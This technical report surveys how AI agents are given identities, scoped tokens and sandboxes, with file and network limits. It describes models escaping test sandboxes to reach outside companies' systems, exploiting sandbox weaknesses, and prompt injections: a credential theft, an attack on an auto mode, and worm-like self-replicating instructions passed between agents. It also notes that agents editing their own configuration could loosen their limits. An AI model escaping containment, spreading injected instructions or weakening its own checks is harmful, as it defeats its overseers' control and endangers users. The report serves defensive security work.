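The data company Snowflake lets an agent act under the user's identity but limits its privileges. In Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents*, an administrator lets agents read data across the whole account but write only to one test database, and blocks the role that reveals personal data. The limit can only remove privileges. It applies only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's, and some outside agents have to identify themselves as agents when they log in. One that used an employee's ordinary login without doing so would presumably avoid the limit.

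Giving agents their own identities solves the problem with the logs and lets a company disable an agent without locking out an employee. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among the organisations that recommended this to NIST. Some of them sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in the recommendation. If a service sees only the agent's identity, however, the agent needs every permission that any of its users might require. A user with few rights can then get the agent to use permissions that the user lacks, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

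A recorded combination avoids both problems. The token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, and a request succeeds only if it is within the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task:

allowed = user ∩ agent ∩ task.

An agent's access can be limited to the operations that both it and its user are permitted to use. If a manager can use all 40 of the payment provider's operations but the agent has permission for only three, the agent can use only those three on the manager's behalf. If a trainee can't issue refunds, the same agent can't issue one for the trainee. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a system of this type in October 2026. In that system, agents have their own identities, their permissions shrink or expire with the task, and they can't obtain authority that their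 users lack.

Using tokens that name both the user and the agent requires services that check both names, and many older services can record only one. It also requires a rule for work that no user requested. For example, an agent that checks for unpaid refunds every night has no user, so its token has to name a system as the subject or treat the agent as acting for itself.

Even supporters of separate identities differ on what an identity should contain. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity lasts. OpenAI describes agent identity as several facets, including the agent's software components, the running program and the current task. The two views are compatible if a log records the stable identifier and the task separately. If the log recorded only the identifier, an investigator could tell that payment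 agent 2 issued a refund but not which complaint led to it.

### How Microsoft removed standing credentials from Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) presents Microsoft's lessons from a year of running it. The company used narrow scopes, short-lived credentials and human approval, but found that these solved only part of the problem. If every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. Standing credentials, which stay available whether or not a task needs them, let the agent work alone but increase the risk. Microsoft also assumed that the agent would eventually do something wrong and could bypass any control within its reach, so the company moved control into the software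 around the model.

Credentials now stay in a separate identity service outside the agent's execution environment. In Microsoft's description, when the agent requests a tool, the identity service issues a short-lived token to the process that runs the tool. The tool makes its call through a network proxy and returns the result to the agent. Each token is for a single tool call and never enters the model's context.

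Microsoft says this makes credential theft "structurally impossible", which seems too strong. The tool's process still receives a token, and Microsoft says the underlying identity tokens last about an hour, so a token leaked from a faulty tool might outlive the call it was for. A misled agent also does not need to steal a token if it can get the same result by requesting the tool.

Removing standing credentials does not remove standing permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels, and a company chooses one when it creates the agent. "Reader" lets the agent's own identity monitor and read selected groups of cloud resources, while "Privileged" also lets it make changes. The agent keeps these roles between tasks. Microsoft notes that administrators can't remove individual permissions and can only withdraw access to a whole resource group.

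If the agent lacks the permissions it needs, it can temporarily borrow a user's, but only someone with the agent's administrator role can authorise this. A company that chooses Reader therefore keeps a person involved in most changes and may face approval fatigue. With Privileged, the agent can work with fewer interruptions, but a mistake could affect everything in the group.

### The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules

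The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its current authorisation rules, published as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and use OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth. Authorisation remains optional. The rules cover tool servers that agents contact over the web. A server that connects directly to a program on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment instead.

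Where the rules apply, the client must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service and must not pass the client's token on.

They are less strict about accumulated permissions. When an agent's token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the request and list the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This "step-up" procedure spares users from approving the same access twice. But an agent that reads customer files in its first task and gets permission to send emails in its second could then do both, a combination an organisation may want to prohibit. The step-up procedure doesn't remove old scopes, so the harness should start each unrelated task with a new, narrow token.

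The first token can also grant too much access. If the server doesn't specify the required scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the rules, that list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but a careless developer could list everything.

According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July revision made six changes to authorisation, none of which introduced a fundamentally new concept. One requires clients to check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response identifies it. Another clarifies that a client can't reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another.

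Companies can also use an extension to manage access to MCP servers centrally. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. Employees log in once instead of approving each server separately. InfoQ (2026) points out that the extension controls who may connect and with which scopes, but doesn't inspect requests after issuing the token. The shop would still need its own policy to refuse a second refund on order 4417.

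### The IETF draft and NIST's project

The guidance by Kasselman and colleagues began as draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They argue that an agent is a workload (a running program that needs an identity like any other) and that existing standards cover most of what it needs.

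WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, discussed the draft at a meeting in June 2026 (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). Most speakers wanted the group to take up the subject. One speaker involved with MCP said the question of how agents should identify themselves came up in every conversation with large companies. Yaron Sheffer also supported the work but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain whether WIMSE's methods could work without OAuth.

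The working group has since adopted the draft, and by September draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but does not make it a standard. The July version also leaves out the hardest step, which is translating the agent's task, usually a request in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. It assumes that someone has already done this.

Under one of its rules, a user's click on "approve" in an agent's own window counts as authorisation only if the authorisation server issues a grant that reflects the approval. Otherwise the service has only the agent's claim that anyone approved anything.

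NIST's project is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, provides a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still accepting more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The centre has not yet published a draft project description, so companies have no finished NIST design to follow.

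### The delay in revocation

A service that verifies a signed token by itself doesn't check with the authorisation server that the token is still valid. This saves time on every request, but revoking the token may have no effect until it expires.

Suppose an attacker starts misusing a 15-minute token as soon as the server issues it. The shop detects the misuse after 4 minutes and stops issuing new tokens, but the service honours the old one until it expires. The misuse continues for another 11 minutes. At ten calls a second, that allows

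11 × 60 × 10 = 6,600 calls

after detection, in addition to the 2,400 before it.

The harm depends on what each call can do. The payment agent's cap of 50 refunds a day would stop further payments after five seconds at that rate, so the token's lifetime hardly affects the financial loss. The case agent has no such cap, so if its token covers all customers, 6,600 calls could expose 6,600 files. Limiting the token to one customer's file would reduce the exposure far more than shortening its lifetime.

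Shorter lifetimes do reduce the delay, at the cost of more renewals. The delay is longest when the agent renews its token just before the shop detects the misuse:

| Token lifetime | Most calls possible after detection | Renewals per hour, 12 agents | Renewals per hour, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 48 | 40,000 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 144 | 120,000 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 720 | 600,000 |

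The load is trivial for the shop. For a company with 10,000 agents, one-minute tokens mean about 167 renewals a second, which is manageable, but the agents depend more on the authorisation server. If that server fails for ten minutes, every agent stops within a minute. With 15-minute tokens and evenly spread renewals, about a third of the agents would have tokens with more than ten minutes left and could keep working throughout the outage.

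For long tasks, a harness can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. This keeps an agent working for hours, but an attacker who obtains the refresh token can also renew access until the authorisation server rejects the token. If an access token expires just as the agent sends a refund, the harness has to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

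Alternatively, the service can check the token with the authorisation server on every call, which is called introspection. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately. But 10,000 agents making ten calls a second would generate 100,000 checks a second, and if the authorisation server failed, all the agents would stop. Red Hat nevertheless wants services to check expiry and revocation on every call. Kasselman and colleagues accept short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, and suggest that services also subscribe to security signals that indicate when to stop accepting a token. Signals create much less load than constant checks, but a service that misses one will accept the token until it expires.

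The shop can use different methods for refunds and reads. Its four payment agents can together issue at most 200 refunds a day, so the payment service can check with the authorisation server before each one with almost no overhead. Reads are more frequent, so a five-minute token for a single customer's file would be a reasonable compromise. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents have derived from it and handed on. OpenAI advises companies to verify that access they have already issued and work that agents have delegated have actually stopped. If each hand-over can only shorten a token's lifetime, no derived token can outlast its parent's original expiry.

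## Container sandboxes and how strongly they separate an agent from its host

Access tokens limit an agent only at services that check them. Suppose the shop's case agent writes a Python script to compare the delivery dates in a customer's order history. Tokens don't restrict what the script does on the machine where it runs, so it can open files, start other programs and fill the memory, as far as its user account allows. A sandbox reduces what the script can reach.

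Some harnesses instead compare each command with a list of approved or forbidden patterns. Willison distrusts such lists and prefers to assume that a command could do anything its process is permitted to do. A list can't cover every way of writing the same operation, and an approved command may run a script that nobody has read.

### What makes up a container

Docker and similar programs build a container from several features of the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and handles every program's access to files, memory and the network.

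Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system. With a separate process namespace, the script can list the container's processes but not the host's. A mount namespace gives it a separate file tree, and a network namespace gives it separate network interfaces. A user namespace can map root, the container's administrator account, to an account with no special rights on the host. Many containers run without a user namespace, so root in the container is also root on the host, limited only by the container's other restrictions.

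Namespaces don't limit resource use, so a script that keeps starting copies of itself could still exhaust the host's resources. Control groups prevent this by capping the memory, processor time and number of processes the container can use.

Other features reduce what the script can ask the kernel to do. Linux divides root's powers into separate privileges, such as changing the system clock, and the container drops most of them before the script starts. A filter called seccomp blocks entire types of system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 types, and a script that compares dates needs only a fraction of them. The filesystem is read-only except for one folder, so the script can save files but can't alter installed programs.

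Administrators can switch off most of these features. A container in Docker's "privileged" mode, for example, keeps root's powers and is only weakly separated from the host. How well a container isolates an agent therefore depends largely on its settings.

### One file-open request in three kinds of sandbox

Suppose the script opens a file called `orders.csv`. It makes the same system call in any sandbox, but different software handles the call. In an ordinary container:

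1. The processor switches from the script to the host's kernel.
2. The seccomp filter checks the type of call. It can't read the file's path, but it permits programs to open files, so it lets the call through.
3. The kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, checks the file's permissions and returns a handle through which the script can read the file.

The host's kernel does all this work, as it would for any other program. If a flaw in the kernel lets the script take control of it, the script also controls the host and every other container on that host.

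Google's gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary process and carries out most Linux system calls itself. This kernel looks up the path in its own file tree and gets the contents from the host, using a much smaller set of system calls than ordinary programs can make. A flaw in gVisor's kernel gives the script control of a process with few rights. To take over the host, the script would normally need another flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

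Perot and Chen let one of their agents run as root in its sandbox and point out that this gives it no root-like access to the host. They gave another sandbox every Linux privilege so that it could run Docker, but those privileges applied only within gVisor.

A microVM has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the script's call. If the contents of `orders.csv` aren't in memory yet, the guest kernel reads them from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, supplies the data from a disk image, which is an ordinary file. The host's kernel handles the monitor's request to read part of that image but never handles the script's request to open `orders.csv`. A flaw in the guest kernel exposes only that virtual machine. To get out of it, the script would need a flaw in the monitor, the processor or the hypervisor, which is the host software that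 runs virtual machines.

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the script's call | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Host software still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host and all its containers | Kernel code behind every call the filter permits |
| gVisor | gVisor's own | A host process with few rights | Kernel code behind the fewer calls gVisor makes |
| MicroVM | The guest's | One virtual machine | The hypervisor and virtual devices |

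Added features can expose more of the host's code to the sandbox. If a microVM shares a folder with the host instead of using only a virtual disk, file-sharing software on the host has to process requests from the guest. Perot and Chen wanted their models to use graphics processors, so they turned on a gVisor option that forwards requests to the host's NVIDIA driver. Code in the sandbox can then reach a flaw in that driver.

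If the shop ran all twelve agents in ordinary containers on one machine, a single kernel flaw could expose all three trust zones, including the payment agents' credentials. The shop could avoid this by giving each zone its own machine or each agent its own microVM.

### Sandlock, a sandbox for developers' own machines

Coding agents often run on a developer's computer, next to private keys and unrelated projects, and may start dozens of short commands a minute. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that containers and microVMs fit this work poorly because they need extra set-up and take time to start. Sandlock instead confines individual commands, without administrator rights or a container image (the package of files from which a container starts).

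Sandlock's threat model assumes that an attacker may have influenced the code inside the sandbox, for instance through a downloaded package or a command the model generated. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the agent's harness and Sandlock's supervisor, a process that monitors the confined program. They exclude kernel flaws, leaks through side channels such as timing, attackers who already have special rights on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Excluding kernel flaws is important because a program in Sandlock calls the host's kernel, as it would in an ordinary container. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs where hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

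Sandlock enforces a rule differently depending on whether the necessary information is available before the program runs. The folders a command may read are known before it starts, so the kernel enforces that rule by itself through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access without administrator rights. Seccomp refuses unwanted types of system call. When a rule depends on a value that appears only while the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to the supervisor.

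While a call is paused, the program could change the address after the supervisor has checked it. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any request that it can't check without leaving such a gap between the check and the action.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing a project's packages requires network access, but running its tests may not, so a harness can have Sandlock cut off the network when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng treat the name of a starting program only as a signal, because hostile code can rename a program, and they rely on the network rule that follows for protection.

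Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. It can also run a task as a chain of stages with different restrictions. One stage might read customer records without network access and pass its result to another that can contact a courier but can't open the records. This enforces the separation between reading and acting that CaMeL relies on. Sandlock doesn't control the content of the data passed between stages, so a compromised stage can still send misleading data to the next.

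Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and exceeding a memory limit, and all ten had the expected result. The checks show that the rules work as written, but nobody in this test tried to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock's limits on memory and processes are weaker than those set by control groups. Wang and Zheng consider them adequate for faulty code but not for a program designed to exhaust the kernel's memory. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on older versions.

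### Start-up times and running costs

Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on an ordinary workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 of which came from the sandbox, and roughly 260 milliseconds in Docker, 44 times as long. An agent that ran 100 such commands, each in a new sandbox, would take less than a second with Sandlock and about 26 seconds with Docker.

A harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by starting one container and running all 100 commands in it. Files and processes left by earlier commands then remain available to later ones, which is useful within a task but risky across tasks. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends managing each sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up in it. The shop's case agent should start a new sandbox for each customer, which at Docker's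 speed would add a quarter of a second per complaint.

The Sandlock paper also lists start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, and 200 for gVisor. It doesn't say how it obtained these figures, and its experiments covered only Sandlock, Docker and programs without a sandbox. The figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that a microVM can start as quickly as a container.

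Once a program is running, the cost depends on what it does. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that answers many small requests:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Response time that 99% of Redis requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | roughly three times as long |
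| Typical round trip for a small network message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Sandlock added almost no overhead in the Redis test because the kernel enforced the rules without involving the supervisor. In the last row, the supervisor handled each message and added about 35 microseconds, which is negligible for an agent that waits a second for a language model's reply. The paper has no comparable figure for file-heavy work, such as building a large program while the supervisor holds back every file change. Coding agents often do this kind of work, and it could be much slower than the Redis result suggests.

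gVisor's cost includes compatibility. Perot and Chen ran three agent systems, a chat server and two web browsers in it, so it supports a wide range of software. But they had to give several containers fixed network addresses because Docker's usual way of finding containers by name didn't work with gVisor's network software. Running Docker inside gVisor also required them to relax some default settings.

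### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of three products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a filesystem that lasts for one session. No code runs on the user's computer. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers apart. But Claude can't work in the user's folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

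Claude Code needs the developer's files and programs, so it runs on the developer's computer in a sandbox built from operating-system features (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux). This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, and it starts quickly because it has no second kernel. An important weakness is that a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the restrictions.

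NVIDIA recommends asking the user for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then allow it repeatedly. Asking each time keeps repeated actions from going unreviewed, but brings back some of the prompts that the sandbox removed.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands. It runs a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel on the user's computer. The only user files in the virtual machine are those in the chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder. A compromised agent could still damage everything in the workspace. The virtual machine also takes longer to start than Claude Code's sandbox, and companies' security software can't monitor what happens inside it.

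Anthropic describes six isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working if the agent became root in the virtual machine. The guest kernel enforces the other four, so an agent that controlled that kernel could presumably remove them.

### Moving the agent loop outside the virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran everything in the virtual machine, including the agent loop (the part of the harness that sends input to the model and carries out its tool requests). No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to exempt a command from the restrictions, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a tired user could lead to an exemption.

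This design made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the loop couldn't start either. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user fix it. Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs.

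That seems right for the code, but the move changes what Cowork's users have to trust. The loop processes the model's text and tool results, both of which an attacker may have influenced. A flaw in how it handles this input used to expose the virtual machine and could now expose the user's account on the host. Because a process again runs outside the boundary, Cowork's safety also depends on Anthropic never giving that process a way to run commands on the host.

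Running the agent's loop outside the sandbox also improves security, because code in the sandbox can't tamper with the loop. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same layout to test models, executing their tool calls in a sandbox. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers for what he calls the external sandbox pattern, in which the agent stays outside and sends code to the server. Users can switch between the servers because all three accept the same requests.

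Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that offer tools through MCP, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated. Some also had to run on the host to reach a local database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to permit. The virtual machine therefore doesn't limit what they can do.

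### A scale for enforcement strength

Developers use the word "sandbox" for everything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a blog post that introduces an open project of the same name, proposes a way to compare them. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for how hard its limit is to bypass. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's guide for evaluators, defines the scores:

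| Score | Name | Can anyone get round the limit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no limit | A script with all its user's rights |
| 1 | Cooperative | Yes, the program inside can | A list of forbidden commands |
| 2 | Software-enforced | Only an operator outside can change it | Namespaces with control groups |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | Not even an operator can weaken it during the session | Namespaces with a system-call filter |
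| 4 | Structural | There is nothing inside to attack | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

Separate scores show weaknesses that a high score elsewhere could hide. The sandbox service E2B gets 4 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker, but 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment. The blog post says the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that this gives a false sense of security. It recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. The guide adds that a limit enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox itself, because a program that escapes is no longer subject to the limit.

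The scores for compute isolation are less convincing. gVisor gets 3, the same as a container with a system-call filter, although the host's kernel directly handles far fewer of the script's requests under gVisor. The scale measures whether anyone can undo a limit, not how much host software remains open to attack. The boundary between 2 and 3 is also unclear. The guide gives "container-level isolation" as an example of 2, but Docker normally adds a system-call filter, which would raise its score to 3. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026) lists namespaces under 3, while the guide lists them under 2. The article is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments.

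Claude Code's score of 3 for compute isolation also looks too high. The guide gives any sandbox with an escape hatch at most 1, and Anthropic describes a process that can run commands without restrictions, which seems to count as an escape hatch.

The project labels its first version as pending community review, and TechRadar reports that evaluators based nearly all the scores on documentation instead of testing the products. The scale also doesn't measure what happens after a sandbox fails, such as whether anyone can stop the agent or how soon a person learns of the problem. For now, the scale is more useful as a list of questions for suppliers than as a ranking.

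### Tools that run outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits only the programs inside it. When an agent requests a tool, the harness may run the tool somewhere else, with different rights. NVIDIA warns that local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands a coding agent's harness runs automatically at certain points, often run outside the sandbox.

The case agent's script might run in a microVM that contains one customer's order history. If the agent also has a customer-search tool that runs on the host under a manager's account, it can use that tool to retrieve every other customer's file. Even though the microVM works correctly, the search tool's permissions determine which customer files the agent can reach.

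NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including hooks, tool calls and the scripts that start MCP servers. Wang and Zheng suggest that a tool server confine each tool call under its own policy, so that a tool for reading calendars can't open private keys. Neither measure helps with a tool meant to act on a remote service. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, explains that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation determines what it may do there. In one of its examples, an agent's permissions specified which reservation endpoint it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. The shop's search tool needs a token for one customer's file, even if the script runs in a strong sandbox.

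### Trusted programs that later run what the agent wrote

An agent can also cause harm outside its sandbox after it has stopped running. A coding agent has to write files in the project folder, which other programs trust. The developer's editor may load settings from it, version-control software may run hooks stored with the project, and a build server may follow instructions in a configuration file. If the agent has changed one of these files, the program that reads it acts on the change with its own permissions. According to the evaluators' guide, even a microVM doesn't prevent this, because files in a shared folder remain after the virtual machine is gone.

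Claude Code had a similar problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that code could run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code acted on a project's settings before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

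NVIDIA wants sandboxes to block agents from writing to configuration files anywhere, including in the project folder. This covers the files that programs are known to run automatically, but someone has to keep the list of those files complete as developers add new tools. It also prevents legitimate work, since a developer may well ask an agent to change the build settings.

No such list can include the project's own source code, because the agent's job is to write it, and someone will eventually run that code. The developer can also run the tests and the build in a sandbox, and review the changes before the code runs anywhere with more rights. Sandlock's option to hold back file changes gives the reviewer a chance to do this, but it doesn't help if they accept every change.

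The refund shop could have this problem even if it employs no programmers. Suppose the case agent saves its date-comparison script in a shared folder, and a nightly job on the accounts computer runs every script there. A changed script would run on the computer that holds the shop's bank records. It would be safer if the agent saved only a table of dates and the nightly job used a script that staff maintain.

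### Whether sandboxing is sufficient

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the systems of outside companies. Security specialists disagree about what this implies for sandboxing.

Some blame the particular sandboxes. The TechRadar article calls the escape from OpenAI's environment a "red herring" and argues the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. But its author couldn't score most of that environment, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it isolated the models' code or files. That weakens his claim, since he couldn't know which missing control would have made the difference. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an open model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, and that the case is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

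Anthropic's incidents support this view more clearly. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems in six of them, across three incidents. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. These runs can't be used to judge how well a sandbox would have contained Claude, because the boundary that everyone relied on didn't exist.

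Correct configuration may not be enough against the most capable agents. In an August 2026 article, the security company Trail of Bits concluded after working with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Tests with the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench showed that language models can identify and exploit weaknesses that researchers have added to container sandboxes.

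The Trail of Bits finding is hard to reconcile with the taxonomy's top score, which is for limits that leave nothing to attack. A virtual machine still depends on a hypervisor and virtual devices, and each optional feature adds software that may contain flaws. The finding may not apply to a microVM with few devices, which exposes less of this software. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's experience that established isolation software held up in its products, because most agents in ordinary use aren't trying to break out, whereas models in cybersecurity tests are told to look for weaknesses. An organisation that runs such tests needs much stronger isolation than the refund shop does.

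Harvard computer scientist James Mickens concludes that sandboxes have to improve. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says that his group published a paper the year before on new software and hardware to make escapes harder, and that some people at the time dismissed the danger as science fiction.

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, raises another objection, which better isolation wouldn't answer. In a passage that Willison reproduces, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes in test runs were able to leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He then imagines personal agents that belong to different people and are connected by email, workplace chat and shared documents. An instruction that takes over one agent and gets it to pass the instruction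 on could then spread like a computer worm. According to Green, OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions of this kind, although nobody has yet seen such an attack in real use.

Supporters of sandboxing can argue that the shared store was a mistake and separate stores would have kept the agents apart. Separate stores work for test runs, which don't need to communicate. But a personal assistant that can't read email or shared documents is of little use to its owner, and a sandbox that lets them in doesn't determine which messages the agent should believe.

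Sandboxes are still the right tool for containing code. In August, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Rehberger concluded that unattended agents should run in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox that has network limits and monitoring but no access to private keys or cloud credentials. For the shop, a microVM would keep a hostile script away from the rest of the machine, but the payment service would still have to check each refund request.

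## Files, network connections and secrets that cross the sandbox boundary

A microVM that let nothing in or out would contain the case agent's script but make it useless to the shop, because the script has to read a customer's order history and save a table of dates. If it also checks those dates against the courier's records, it needs a network connection and a key that the courier accepts. The sandbox needs an opening for each of these. An agent can use an open folder to damage files or leave one that another program later runs. A network connection can carry data out, and anyone who obtains the key can use the shop's courier account.

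### File access modes

Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine access to folders on the user's computer in one of three modes, which Anthropic calls read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete. The shop could give the script the order history as read-only and a separate, empty folder as read-write for its results. The no-delete mode suits a folder whose files an agent has to edit but should never delete. It offers less protection against a hostile instruction, because the agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

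A permitted folder may contain a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere. The software has to work out where the link leads before it checks whether the agent may open the file. Otherwise, it may approve a file outside the folder.

Claude Code's sandbox has looser defaults. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can write only in the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer unless someone blocks particular folders. Development tools often need some files outside the project, such as the user's shell settings. NVIDIA would allow only strictly necessary reads, ideally just while the sandbox starts.

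### Extra protection for configuration files

Write access to a project folder normally includes its configuration files, some of which control the agent. These may list the commands it can run without asking, or contain instructions that it reads at the start of every session. An agent that can edit them can loosen its own limits or save a planted instruction that it will read in later sessions. If the project is shared, the change also reaches everyone who downloads it. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking the agent from editing these files even if the user clicks "approve", so that a person has to make any changes directly.

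Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source program that can enclose all of Claude Code, applies part of this rule automatically. It blocks writes to several high-risk files in the project, including version-control hooks and the settings for tool servers, even if the user has made the folder writable. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the protected files at launch, so it doesn't cover a project the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after an unattended run.

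Claude Code also has to write to its own settings folder to work. Some files there can add hooks or permissions that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. The runtime doesn't protect all of these files, so the user has to block writes to the rest.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent that can read private keys and contact any address can send the keys out. An agent with no network access but free use of the disk may be able to change the system to give itself network access. Anthropic therefore considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both file and network access.

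Either limit would have stopped the credential theft in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. A deceived employee gave Claude a malicious prompt from an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, and the theft was one step among routine set-up tasks. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too.

Claude Code's default sandbox might not have been enough, however. It lets commands read most files, so the credentials would have stayed readable unless someone had blocked that folder. It blocks connections to new destinations until the user allows them, but the user here was the employee who had already fallen for the email. Administrators can set the sandbox to refuse unlisted destinations without asking, which would have worked whatever the employee believed.

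### Lists of destinations and the proxy that enforces them

Egress control usually starts by blocking all outbound traffic. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the AI evaluator METR, describes Hawk, the platform METR runs its tests on. By default, a sandbox in Hawk can contact only the other containers in the same test and an internal service that looks up network names. At Hawk's strict level, the person who sets up the evaluation has to name every other destination the sandbox can reach, and a task can't add its own.

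A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list. If the shop used a proxy like METR's, the script's request for a parcel's status would go through these steps:

1. The script sends the request to the proxy, because the sandbox has no other route to the courier.
2. The proxy looks for the courier's host name on the list. The match has to be exact, so permission for `example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`.
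3. The proxy looks up the host's address and refuses private ones, so that an approved name can't lead to the shop's internal systems.
4. The proxy checks the type of request. Unless a rule says otherwise, it accepts only types meant for reading, with practically no attached data.
5. The proxy forwards the request and records the host, the path and the outcome.

The fourth step lets an agent download a project from GitHub but not upload one. Data can still leak, because even a read request contains text the agent chooses, and some sites make changes in response to such requests. METR's rules can therefore also restrict an agent to particular paths on a host.

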